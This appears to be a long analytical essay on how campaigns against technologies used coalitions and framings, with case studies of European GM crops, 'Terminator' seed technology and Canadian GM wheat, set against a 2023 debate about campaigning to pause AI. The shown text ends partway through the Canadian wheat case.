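# Coalitions and framings in campaigns against technologies: GM crops, nuclear power, solar geoengineering and the lessons for AI

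## What counts as a coalition, a frame and a success

Campaigns against technologies are organised attempts to stop, delay or restrict the development or use of a technology. Since the 1970s, such campaigns have targeted nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, police use of face recognition, and solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the 2020s, people began to campaign in much the same way against data centres and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Some campaigns won, some lost, and a few won in one country but lost in another. To explain these outcomes, researchers usually look at who took part, how the campaigners described the problem and what opportunities the political system gave them. Whether a campaign won does not show whether the technology was dangerous.

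People who worry about AI have argued among themselves over these precedents. In September 2023 several of them contributed to the *AI Pause Debate*, a collection of posts on the costs and benefits of slowing some kinds of AI progress. On 23 October Stephen Clare followed with an essay, "Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics". He drew on the example of English opponents of housebuilding, who seldom say they are against houses. They ask for houses that are affordable, that existing residents like and that don't harm wildlife, and if developers can't meet those conditions, the houses aren't built. Clare's main example was the Campaign to Protect Rural England, whose work in the 1940s helped to shape a planning system that grants permission sparingly and often with onerous conditions. He thought the opponents were wrong about housing but recommended their method to AI campaigners.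 He argued that campaigners should stop asking for a pause and ask instead that companies prove their models safe, with independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people whose work automation disrupts. He thought this would be easier to sell and closer to what most of them want, which is safe progress.

Gideon Futerman replied that the cases most like AI support the opposite view, because opponents of GM crops, nuclear power and solar geoengineering had openly opposed the technology. He cited Charlie Harrison's study of the GM protests and the Saami Council's support for a call for Harvard to shut down a geoengineering experiment. He thought injustice might be a good message to rally around, but allowed that "pause" may not be the best rallying word and that calls for a moratorium (a halt for a limited or open-ended period, by law or in practice) were not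 the only useful thing a campaign could do.

One participant thought housing was a weak comparison because it involves no geopolitical rivalry and builders are far less powerful than AI firms. Another cited survey estimates that 51 per cent of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. The estimates also had 70 per cent saying that government should regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21 per cent saying it should not.

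### Frames and demands

In the sociology of protest, a frame is a campaign's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. The sociologists Ryan and Gamson describe it as an organising idea that holds together a set of symbols and arguments, and favours some ways of talking about an issue while pushing others out of view.

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and assigns blame. Prognostic framing sets out what should happen instead and how to get there. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part, since many people will accept a diagnosis without acting on it.

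Each task can fail separately. Peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s agreed on the danger but disagreed about whether its cause was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. This mattered because a diagnosis narrows the range of remedies that seem reasonable. The call to act can also backfire. Disarmament activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and compensated by appealing to duty. The same problem presumably affects any risk frame, meaning a frame based on the probability and size of a harm.

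An injustice frame presents identifiable people or firms as wronging others. Gamson's *Talking Politics* (1992) lists three components of the frames that move people to act: injustice, agency (the belief that "we" can change something) and identity (a "we" with some "they" on the other side). By injustice he meant moral indignation, an emotionally charged judgement that psychologists call a hot cognition. This indignation requires human actors who have motives and carry part of the blame. Gamson thought hunger, disease and poverty were likely to remain abstractions unless somebody identified an adversary.

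Gamson also claimed that all frames for collective action are injustice frames. Benford and Snow found little support for that, since many religious and self-help movements may do without one, but they did find injustice frames in nearly all movements for political or economic change. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren et al., 2008), a later research synthesis, kept the same components, perceived injustice, perceived efficacy and social identity. But this literature is mostly about whether people take part in collective action, and Futerman's suggestion also requires that they achieve what they campaign for.

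Whether a danger also counts as an injustice depends a good deal on how it is described. A reactor leak that an engineer treats as a risk to be estimated becomes an injustice to the neighbours once they learn that the company knew about the faulty valve. Gamson chose nuclear power as one of his four issues partly because it looked technical and did not seem to divide Americans along any major social line. He later decided that he had constructed these traits himself and that they were not properties of the issue.

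A campaign's demands are separate from its reasons. Explicit opposition means demanding that the technology be stopped or banned, while conditional opposition means demanding that it meet conditions, such as proof of safety, consent, labelling or payment of costs, before it goes ahead. Either demand can be made for either reason, and Clare's essay and the replies to it contain something close to all four pairings.

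| | Injustice frame | Risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit opposition | Stop the AI industry, because it imposes a risk of extinction on people who never consented | Do not build AI, because it could kill everyone |
| Conditional opposition | Make AI companies compensate the people whose livelihoods they disrupt | Make AI companies pass independent safety audits before release |

Clare was arguing about the demand, while Futerman was arguing about the demand and the reason together, and evidence for one argument is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. If a campaign both called for a ban and accused a company of wrongdoing, its victory doesn't show whether the call for a ban, the accusation or the combination led to it.

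Some cases don't fit these categories neatly. Clare thought the Campaign to Protect Rural England drew on love of the English countryside, which is an attachment to something people would hate to lose and not, strictly, an injustice or a risk. A conditional demand can also amount to a ban. Clare wrote that nobody knows how to mitigate the dangers of advanced AI, and one respondent concluded that a company required to prove safety could therefore release nothing, so Clare was in effect asking for a pause. It seems best to classify a demand by its wording and consider its practical effect separately.

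A movement can pursue more than one goal at once. One wing of the American movement against the death penalty wants abolition, while another, made up of litigators, tries to save its clients one by one. Benford and Snow report that remedies are among the main points on which organisations within a movement differ.

### Partners, bootleggers and openings

A coalition partner is an organised group that joins a campaign while keeping its own aims, such as a farmers' union that marches with environmentalists or a church that signs their petition. To keep its partners, a campaign needs a frame that includes their concerns. West German activists who campaigned against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the late 1980s linked their case to the concerns of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Gerhards and Rucht, the sociologists who studied them, proposed that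 a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, provided the problems plausibly connect. But in other movements that Benford and Snow review, organisations that broadened their frames to attract new supporters ended up quarrelling internally over purity, efficiency and turf.

Groups can be allies without joining a coalition. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, uses the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for the day. Regulators were content with a rule that was easy to administer. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, got the idea in an earlier government post. While reviewing costly regulations there, he was surprised to find that people from the regulated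 industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing the rules.

"Baptists and bootleggers" now stands for any pairing of a moral cause with a private interest that profits from the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory crude and noted that others had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The label is easy to apply, but the fact that a firm gains from a restriction does not show that the firm helped bring it about, and campaigners may not know they have a bootlegger.

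How far a campaign gets with its partners also depends on the political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system that make it more or less open to protest. These include its formal institutions, how the authorities usually deal with challengers, and how the parties are aligned. Gamson adds less stable factors that can open or close opportunities, including crises, shifts in public sentiment and the electoral cycle.

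A veto point is a place in law, politics or the market where one actor can stop a project. A council that can refuse planning permission holds one, and so does a supermarket chain whose refusal to stock a product would make it fail. A trigger event is a widely reported event that quickly changes how the public sees a technology, as a reactor accident may. Public alarm after an accident helps a campaign more when it reaches someone who holds a veto point.

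### Four grades of success

Movements can have many kinds of outcome. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb mentions shifts in the federal budget, media coverage of sexual harassment cases and the hiring of extra police, and notes that many scholars have tried to classify them. Four grades are enough for campaigns against a technology.

The smallest success is a single cancelled project, such as a reactor, an experiment or a data centre. A campaign closes a market when buyers, retailers or regulators shut the technology out of a whole country or sector, with or without a law. A new law binds everyone in a jurisdiction and may ban the technology or only set conditions for it. Lasting decline means that construction or use of the technology falls and stays low for years after the protests subside.

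Campaigns need not reach these grades in order. Shops can close a market that the legislature left open, and a law can pass and change very little. A moratorium may close a market and then lapse before any lasting decline. The grades also don't measure whether campaigners got what they asked for. If a conditional campaign wins a strict safety law and companies comply and carry on, it has fully achieved its aim without stopping the technology.

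If Yandle's argument is right, a restriction that came out of a hard-won political bargain will probably last, because it has organised beneficiaries who will make it hard for reformers to remove until new technology, changed costs or new information gives some of them a reason to stop supporting it.

Some campaigners care about other results. One of Clare's respondents valued the pause campaign chiefly for the stigma it could attach to the AI industry, which he expected to deprive companies of funding, recruits and status faster than any regulation would. He may be right, but stigma is hard to measure until it leads to a cancelled project or a closed market.

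### Why influence is hard to prove

Showing that a campaign succeeded in this sense is fairly easy, but showing that it caused the outcome is much harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Another participant in the 2023 exchange argued that extreme demands bring moderate ones into the mainstream, citing the climate group Extinction Rebellion, which called for net-zero British emissions by 2025 before a 2050 target became ordinary policy. That may well be right, but Britain may also have been heading for the 2050 target already, and the order of events is consistent with both explanations. Likewise, a utility that cancels a reactor during a protest may have done so because of costs.

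The choice of cases makes matters worse. Futerman drew his lesson from successful campaigns against technologies, and Clare drew his from one very successful campaign against houses. If the losers used the same frames and made the same demands, then what the winners had in common explains nothing. Research on framing has suffered from a similar gap. Benford (1997), who had helped to found the field, was still calling for systematic empirical studies more than two decades after its founding text. Three years later Benford and Snow described a study of feminism in the Czech Republic as one of the few to examine a framing that failed. (Many Czech women had experienced paid work as something the communist state forced on them, and the language of equality had little appeal.)

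Campaigns do not choose their frames at random. A study by Valocchi, cited by Benford and Snow, found that the "rights" frame prevailed within the American civil rights movement because of who controlled the funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed. A frame that prevails this way will look effective even if funding and elite support were the main reasons for the movement's success.

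The usual explanation for why a frame works is that it "resonates". Benford and Snow break this down into credibility and salience. A frame is credible when its claims are consistent with one another and with the campaign's conduct, when the campaign can point to evidence for them, and when people trust the speakers, which is why disarmament groups put former members of the defence establishment on their platforms. A frame is salient when it touches beliefs that are central to people's lives, matches their daily experience and fits the stories their culture already tells. Calling a frame resonant because its campaign won is circular. An observer can avoid this by checking most of these conditions before the result is known, although Benford and Snow present much of the breakdown as hypothesis and say that some parts lack a direct test.

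Following one technology through several places partly solves this problem. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies, and remarked that such comparisons were rare even though similar movements in different settings were easy to find. Reactors work on the same physics in every country, and activists borrow one another's arguments, so a difference in results points towards local causes such as the courts, the parties, the state of the market or the available partners. If campaigns using the same frame succeed in one country and fail in another, the frame is not sufficient for success, and if some campaigns succeed without an injustice frame, that frame is not necessary. The method is limited because there are few cases and countries differ in many ways at once. The cases also affect one another, since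 an accident in one country frightens voters in its neighbours, and a company that loses one market may become more cautious about the next.

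## Genetically modified crops in Western Europe

In the second half of the 1990s a handful of companies, most prominently the American firm Monsanto, tried to sell much the same genetically modified (GM) seeds in the United States and Western Europe. American farmers adopted them within a few years. In Western Europe, supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, governments stopped approving new varieties and few farmers ever planted any. By 2018 GM crops covered more than 70 million hectares in the United States and roughly 0.1 million in Europe.

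Scientists make a GM crop by inserting genes into a plant's DNA, often genes from another species. Most early commercial varieties either survived a particular weedkiller, so farmers could spray the whole field, or produced their own insecticide. This saved farmers work and money, but shoppers got little beyond marginally lower prices, so they could easily refuse GM food.

At first, the GM crop industry had little reason to worry about public opposition in Europe. Activists had questioned the technology's safety since the 1980s, but most people had not heard of it. From 1990, European rules required companies to get permission before field-testing or selling a GM crop. Many people in the industry and in the European Commission, the EU's executive, hoped these rules would also prevent public opposition, according to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne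 and colleagues, 2001).

### From the first cargoes to the halt in approvals

In March 1996 British ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease"). Officials had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Later that year the first cargoes of GM soya arrived from the United States, mixed with ordinary beans. In February 1997 Scottish researchers presented Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Both BSE and Dolly seem to have been trigger events for opposition to GM soya, although neither had any logical connection with it.

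Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose in nearly every EU country, including from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 in Greece and from 33 to 51 in Britain. Gaskell and colleagues (2000), in *Biotechnology and the European public*, analysed a survey from November 1999 and found that Europeans still supported other uses of biotechnology, in medicine and the environment. They concluded that people reject the risks of a new biotechnology when they see a real moral difficulty in it or no real benefit. The cause of the shift in opinion on food is harder to identify, because press coverage grew and became more hostile while campaigners were stepping up their work, and many countries were already fairly sceptical.

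The politics moved at about the same pace. European law let a government suspend an approved crop on its own territory if it had grounds to think the crop dangerous. Several governments did so from 1997, with Austria and Luxembourg among the first. In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and by the spring of 1999 the other big British chains had followed. Marris and colleagues describe the same pattern on a larger scale, with big food distributors pledging to keep GM products out of at least their own brands and manufacturers changing their recipes.

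After an approval in April 1998, the EU approved no more GM crops for some years. At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to deny any crop the majority it needed. The Commission could legally have approved crops when the governments were deadlocked, but it chose not to.

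The European moratorium began as conditional opposition. The five governments insisted that labelling and traceability come first, which in practice meant a halt, but they did not say that GM crops were unacceptable.

Accounts of the moratorium give different dates for its end, usually between 2002 and 2004. A stricter directive on the release of GM organisms took effect in October 2002, and the EU passed the labelling and traceability rules in 2003, which largely met the five governments' condition. But the Commission authorised nothing new until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn for food. Since the governments had threatened to stop approvals, it seems fairest to measure the halt by the gap between approvals, which was about six years. Its effects on farming lasted much longer, as the figures for 2018 show.

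### Why the supermarkets gave way

Retailers had closed much of the market to GM products before ministers acted. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, argues that research on social movements had paid too little attention to targets other than the state. She supplements the concept of political opportunity structure with an "industry opportunity structure", meaning the features of an industry that make it easier or harder for a campaign to change what firms do. She counts these features among the primary reasons the anti-GM movement succeeded in Western Europe.

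Monsanto sold GM soya seed to farmers, who liked it and whom European campaigners could hardly reach. The crop then passed through traders and food manufacturers to supermarkets, whose customers' opinions were changing. In Britain a few large chains sold most of the groceries, and each put its own name on thousands of products. Shoppers would therefore blame the chain for any scandal about an ingredient, which was a realistic worry after BSE.

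Giving up GM ingredients also cost the chains little. Soya and maize mostly enter processed food in small amounts, as oil, starch or lecithin, and manufacturers could buy conventional supplies or use something else. Shoppers would not miss the GM versions. The supermarkets had not invested in the technology, so they had nothing to write off. Once the Iceland chain had dropped GM ingredients, any chain that kept them gave its rivals a point of difference to advertise.

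Animal feed offers a rough test of this explanation, because avoiding GM crops cost much more there. European livestock eat a great deal of imported soya, and the supermarkets' pledges mostly still allowed meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed. Some British chains required GM-free feed for their own-brand poultry, but several dropped the requirement in 2013 because supplies had become hard to secure. Public attitudes to GM ingredients and to meat from GM-fed animals can't have differed that much, so the difference in cost seems a better explanation.

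Unlike a government ban in one country, a retailer's refusal also changes demand back up the supply chain, because manufacturers then ask traders for conventional soya and the traders ask growers. By 2001, Marris and colleagues had already reported major international effects on food production and trade.

*From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) examines how the movement against biotechnology affected decision-making inside German pharmaceutical firms. Protest weakened the executives who championed biotechnology, divided the leadership and made investment look more uncertain. Whether a firm then moved money away from projects in Germany depended on how it made decisions. These firms made medicines, which the public liked much better than GM food, so the study is only indirect evidence about seed companies. But it shows how a campaign can affect a company without persuading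 its leaders.

The publisher's description of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) credits protest with larger effects. In the late 1990s, according to the description, some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions altogether. The protests were probably one reason, but crop prices were also low in those years, and investors were losing patience with companies that combined medicines and seeds.

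### Who took part

The movement was small by the standards of the anti-nuclear protests. Few, if any, demonstrations against GM crops in the late 1990s appear to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Activists got into the newspapers by other means, such as occupying a Monsanto office dressed as superheroes or stripping at the World Food Summit. The industry had far more money and responded with advertising, including a 1998 Monsanto campaign in Europe that cost about $5 million. It was defending a market in GM seed that grew from roughly $75 million in global sales in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999.

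Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied most of the staff, publicity stunts and contacts between countries. They could find out which products contained GM soya and embarrass the shops that sold them. Consumer organisations had a different sort of credibility because they dealt with food prices and safety every day, were hard to dismiss as enemies of progress, and were an obvious source of demands for labelling. Churches and other religious groups could speak with more authority than environmental groups about the limits of what people should do to living things.

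Small farmers mattered for similar reasons. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union that opposed industrial agriculture, could answer the charge that only city people disliked GM crops. Its arguments were first about risk and later about globalisation and the power of multinational companies over farmers.

Unlike the other partners, Green parties held government office. In June 1999 both France and Italy had Green environment ministers, and these two countries provided most of the votes behind the five governments' declaration. Germany also had a Green environment minister but did not join the five.

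Campaigners first targeted retailers and later gained them as allies. Retailers were hardly coalition partners, since they had no objection to biotechnology, but they held the most useful veto point in the dispute.

The partners had somewhat different goals. A consumer group that asks for labels accepts that GM food will be on sale, while Greenpeace wanted it off the market. In Europe, labelling satisfied both for a time because shops were afraid to stock anything that carried the label. If shoppers had been indifferent, the two groups would have had much more to disagree about.

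### The case against the protectionist explanation

One popular explanation of the moratorium is trade protection. On this account, European farmers wanted to keep out cheap American soya and maize, and environmentalists gave them a respectable reason, as Baptists did for bootleggers in Yandle's theory. The United States had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it has some basis. Some European maize growers gained from weaker competition, and the Confédération paysanne was openly hostile to free trade in food.

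But most large farms supported GM crops, as did agrochemical companies, research institutes and some member governments, and the campaigners beat them. Europe's own major biotechnology firms also lost their home market. The policy was also badly designed as protection, because the soya that the EU had approved in 1996 remained legal. European farmers kept importing it for their animals, since they could not grow nearly enough protein feed themselves.

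The order of events is another difficulty. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients because they feared their customers' reaction, without needing pressure from a farmers' lobby. Some companies came to favour stricter EU-wide rules because the patchwork of national bans was worse for them.

Most producers with a stake in keeping GM crops out emerged later. Organic farmers and makers of "GM-free" food built businesses on the distinction between GM and non-GM products once it existed, and they are now among its most determined defenders. They help to explain why the restrictions lasted rather than why they began.

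### Raids on fields and seed stores

Some campaigners destroyed GM seed and crops. In January 1998 members of the Confédération paysanne broke into a Novartis depot at Nérac, in south-western France, and spoiled GM maize seed. They used their trial to argue against the technology and the companies behind it. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists led by Lord Melchett, the organisation's British director, cut down part of a test field of GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage the following year.

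It is hard to show that such raids changed the outcome. The Lyng action came after the supermarkets' pledges and a month after the ministers' declaration, so it cannot have caused either. The Nérac action came early enough to affect policy, and the court trial brought the union a lot of publicity, but nobody can say what French policy would have been without it. Companies and institutes ran far fewer field trials in the EU after the late 1990s. Raids made field trials more expensive and could ruin a season's data, but a company with no approvals and no customers had little reason to run them anyway.

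Destroying trial crops did not always stop the research. In Britain, activists damaged some of the fields in the government's farm-scale evaluations, which compared GM herbicide-tolerant crops with conventional ones, but the researchers finished the programme. Their 2003 results showed that fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than fields of conventional varieties, while fields of GM maize had more. The trials gave campaigners some of their better evidence against GM crops, although a few campaigners had tried to stop them.

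### What people objected to

Campaigners objected to GM crops for several reasons. The word "Frankenfoods" suggested that scientists were making something unnatural, an objection that requires no particular victim and resembles the love of countryside in Clare's housing example. A more pointed complaint, about consumer choice, was that somebody had put GM soya into people's food without telling them. Campaigners also objected to corporate control and named the culprits, above all Monsanto, with its seed patents and its interest in a technique for making seeds sterile. This objection was an injustice frame in Gamson's full sense. Finally, they cited unknown risk, arguing that nobody could yet tell what these plants would do to health or wildlife, so governments should wait.

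In principle, these accounts lead to different demands. Labels would fully address the complaint about choice but do nothing about Monsanto's market power. Better testing would address the worry about risk, at least in part, but would not make the crops any more natural.

The campaigners' accounts can be compared with what people said in focus groups run by Marris and colleagues, where nobody was campaigning. The researchers held 55 sessions between September 1998 and October 1999, 11 each in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They chose groups that they expected to disagree with each other. To their surprise, the arguments were much the same in every country and in nearly every group, and they stayed the same over the year, even though the public controversy in Britain and France intensified sharply.

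Most participants were ambivalent about GM crops and asked many questions. They wanted to know who needed these products, who would benefit, and who had decided to develop them. They also asked why nobody had told the public before the food was in the shops, whether regulators could stand up to such large companies, and who would pay if something went wrong.

Most of the participants knew little about genetics, but the researchers did not think that ignorance explained their worries. Participants drew on what they knew about how institutions behave. They constantly brought up BSE as an example of how regulators and companies normally behaved, and they expected the same again with GM crops.

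This makes the campaigners' frames look less separate. People called GM crops unnatural, but they did not think pesticides or conventional breeding were natural either. They wanted labels partly so that they could boycott the products and signal other concerns to manufacturers, and partly so that any harm could be traced. They did not ask for zero risk. They assumed that science could not foresee everything, and it bothered them when officials denied this. They reacted very badly to the industry's claim that GM crops would feed the world, which they saw as a marketing ploy. Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002), an item from a French news service on GM crops, quotes Wynne as attributing the conflict to how institutions handle these questions, not to the technology.

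For these participants, then, the risk frame and the injustice frame were hardly distinct. They worried about the danger because they distrusted the authorities, who had imposed the risk without asking, had been wrong before and would probably not suffer the harm themselves. This does not establish that the injustice frame won the campaign, since 55 group discussions cannot show how common a view is or what anyone did about it.

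Polls showed opposition rising steeply between 1996 and 1999, while the arguments in the focus groups barely changed. These findings are compatible, because poll respondents choose a side while focus group participants explain their reasons, and much of the rise in opposition may have come before the first session. The similarity of the arguments across countries does rule out the idea that people cared in some countries and not in others. Spanish participants raised the same worries as British ones, yet Spain went on to grow nearly all of the EU's GM maize. Campaigners could draw on public unease in every country, but they could not turn it into the same result.

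### The same firms in the United States

American campaigners had some successes but never came close to stopping GM crops. They exposed an unapproved GM maize in food, and their pressure contributed to rules that make farmers plant refuges of ordinary crops to slow the spread of resistant insects.

In the United States, one set of federal agencies decided for the whole country, so campaigners had no member governments that could form a blocking minority or ban a crop alone, as Luxembourg did. The country also had no food scandal on the scale of BSE and no Green ministers. Some scholars add a cultural explanation, that Europeans were more receptive to moral arguments about food and nature. This is plausible, although it is easy to exaggerate how much more cautious Europeans are in general.

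The state of the market also mattered. In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most GM food in shops. The demand was modest and conditional, and supporters spoke of a right to know. The measure had led comfortably in the polls, but it lost by about 51 per cent to 49 after seed companies and food manufacturers outspent its supporters several times over and warned that labels would raise grocery bills.

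By 2012, when Californians rejected mandatory labelling of GM food, roughly nine-tenths of American soya and maize was GM. A British supermarket in 1998 could avoid GM ingredients by changing a few suppliers, but an American food company in 2012 would have had to rebuild its supply chain or label nearly everything it sold, so it had good reason to fight the measure. Much the same framing and demand had helped to close the European market, so neither can have been enough by itself. Timing may explain a good part of the difference, since the European campaign began as the first cargoes were arriving and the Californians voted some sixteen years later.

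American rules may become even looser. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026), which favours the change, reports that the Department of Agriculture is considering a complete departure from the biotechnology rules it has applied since the late 1980s.

### Gene-edited plants and the law of 2026

The EU has kept its strict rules for older kinds of GM crop but adopted looser ones for many newer kinds. New genomic techniques let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point or add genes from a plant it could naturally cross with. In 2018, in a case brought by the Confédération paysanne and others, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from new mutagenesis techniques fell under the existing GMO law. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023. The resulting Regulation 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.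 Until then, according to the Commission, the old rules continue to cover these plants.

The regulation creates two categories, which the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities verify that a plant qualifies, breeders can sell it exempt from most GMO rules, and only the seed needs a label. Plants with more complex changes go into category 2, where risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labelling remain compulsory and governments may ban cultivation. Organic farmers may use neither category, but they keep their organic status if an unavoidable trace of category 1 plants is present.

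Category 1 excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides. These two traits dominated the first generation of GM crops, so the new law would not ease the rules for the varieties people fought over in the 1990s. Critics got less of what they wanted on patents. Earlier proposals would have excluded NGT plants from patenting, but *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape* (Reddie & Grose, 2026) notes that the final text mostly requires transparency, for instance by making applicants disclose the relevant patents.

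Much of the farming and food industry supports the new law. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* (2026) reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent farm organisations and co-operatives across Europe, called the vote a "landmark decision". A coalition of 30 food-chain groups also welcomed it, according to *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) from ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. Supporters now talk about drought, pests and reduced pesticide use, which gives them a better account of who benefits than Monsanto had in 1998.

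The organic and GM-free sectors remain opposed. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, objects that the law violates the precautionary principle and takes away consumers' freedom to choose. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austrian producers of GM-free food, worries about how they will keep their supplies separate without labels or tracing (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, 2026). Both asked the Austrian government, which had voted against the law, to support Slovakia's legal challenge.

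Slovakia's government decided on that challenge on 2 September 2026. The appeal behind it had unusually varied signatories, including beekeepers, hunters, bakers, feed manufacturers and Greenpeace, as TASR's *Premiér* (2026) reports. In a second case, from Germany, eight companies and four farming associations argue that the number of changes to a plant's DNA is not a scientific measure of its risk, and that pollen will carry edited genes into their crops and endanger their certification, according to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026). The campaign site GMWatch reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (2026) that the EU courts had registered both cases by 23 September.

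England, outside the EU, passed its own law on "precision-bred" plants in 2023, and its rules are also being challenged in court. Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported in October that the case was due back before the High Court in November and could force changes to the rules. In the EU, BIO AUSTRIA wants no releases of the new plants until the judges have ruled. But a lawsuit does not automatically suspend an EU regulation, so the new rules will apply from July 2028 unless the courts intervene.

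## Genetically modified crops where farmers held the decision

Supermarkets and ministers in Europe rejected GM crops before most farmers there had to decide whether to plant them. Elsewhere, farmers often had more power over the outcome because they could buy the seed, refuse it or grow it without permission. Campaigners usually presented farmers as victims of the seed companies. Some farmers agreed, but others wanted the seed enough to plant it illegally.

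### Seed that would not grow again

On 3 March 1998 the American cotton-seed company Delta & Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. A farmer could sell the harvest as usual but could not replant it, and would have to buy new seed every year.

The design relied on three added genes. The first made a toxin that would kill a seed's embryo, but a piece of DNA in front of the gene kept it from working. The second made an enzyme that could cut this piece out. The third made a protein that kept the enzyme gene switched off, so the company could grow as many generations of fertile seed as it needed. Before selling the seed, the company would soak it in a chemical such as the antibiotic tetracycline, which would cause the plant to make the enzyme and remove the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop would still grow normally, because the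 toxin gene became active only when the next seeds were nearly ripe.

The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), a small campaign group in Winnipeg that later became the ETC Group, called this the "Terminator", as Fedco Seeds' *Terminator Technology* recounts. Its press release that May, *Biotech Activists Oppose the Terminator Technology* (1998), warned that farm families might have to stop saving seed after 12,000 years of doing so. RAFI also wrote a letter for supporters to send, which *The threat of "Terminator" Gene Technology to farmers and food biodiversity* reproduces. The letter called the technology immoral, said it had no agronomic benefit and violated farmers' rights, and asked the Department of Agriculture to abandon its patent applications.

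This was the clearest injustice frame in the GM dispute. It had victims, culprits and an obvious motive, and people could understand it without knowing any genetics. Monsanto, already famous, became its villain after bidding for Delta & Pine Land in May 1998. RAFI explicitly opposed the technology rather than asking for labels or further tests.

The technology had defenders. According to Purdue News, the law professor Drew Kershen said its inventors first developed it in 1993 to protect the environment, presumably because sterile seed would make it harder for GM plants to spread. Seed companies were interested because they could sell GM seed without having to make farmers sign contracts or sue those who broke them, though neither this nor the environmental use gave farmers a better crop.

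The companies soon conceded. In June 1999 AstraZeneca told the secretariat of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity that it would not commercialise sterile seed, according to ETC Group (1999). That October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, made the same promise in an open letter to Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation. Conway was a useful ally to the campaign because he supported GM crops for poor farmers and had personally urged Monsanto's directors to drop sterile seed.

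In May 2000 the members of the Convention recommended that governments not approve such crops for field trials until scientific data justified doing so, or for sale until researchers had assessed their ecological and social effects. This conditional moratorium had no legal force, and the United States had not joined the Convention. RAFI's *New Terminator patent goes to Syngenta* called on the Convention's 2002 meeting to ban the technology, but the meeting did not ban it.

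Monsanto gave up very little with its promise. *Monsanto Sacks Sterile Seeds* (1999) quotes Shapiro's letter, in which he wrote that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, and that the technology was at least five years from the market and might never work. Monsanto also kept its research on switching other traits on and off, according to PANNA, a campaign group against pesticides. Despite the controversy, the Department of Agriculture agreed to license the patents to Delta & Pine Land in 2001, as RAFI's *USDA Says Yes to Terminator* (2001) reported. In 2006, when Monsanto was again buying Delta & Pine Land, critics noticed that Monsanto's pledge now covered only food crops, which left out cotton. Even so, nobody has ever sold sterile seed to farmers, so the campaign seems to have kept it off the market. Monsanto continued to sell its ordinary GM seed, which it protected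 with patents and contracts.

### Wheat that the buyers did not want

Farmers on the Canadian prairies had few objections to GM crops in general. By 2001 many of them grew canola (a type of oilseed rape) genetically modified to survive Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Monsanto then proposed to sell them Roundup Ready wheat, which had the same trait.

In July 2001 nine organisations announced that they would oppose it. Six of them were farm or rural bodies, including the National Farmers Union and the Canadian Wheat Board, and the others included Greenpeace and the Council of Canadians, a citizens' group. They spent nearly three years holding news conferences, collecting testimony and writing policy papers, according to Alternatives Journal.

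The Wheat Board was the most important member of the coalition. At the time it was the only body that could legally export prairie wheat, and farmers elected most of its directors. Its surveys found that more than 80 per cent of its customers did not want GM wheat. It was hard to accuse the board of disliking modern farming, and it knew its customers better than Monsanto did.

Prairie wheat travels through shared grain elevators and railway wagons, so a few farmers growing the GM variety could have cost all the others their sales in Japan and Europe. Even farmers who would have liked the seed had reason to worry about their neighbours planting it. Farmers who already grew Roundup Ready canola also objected that stray wheat plants resistant to the same weedkiller would be harder to remove from their fields. Organic growers feared that contamination would end their business.

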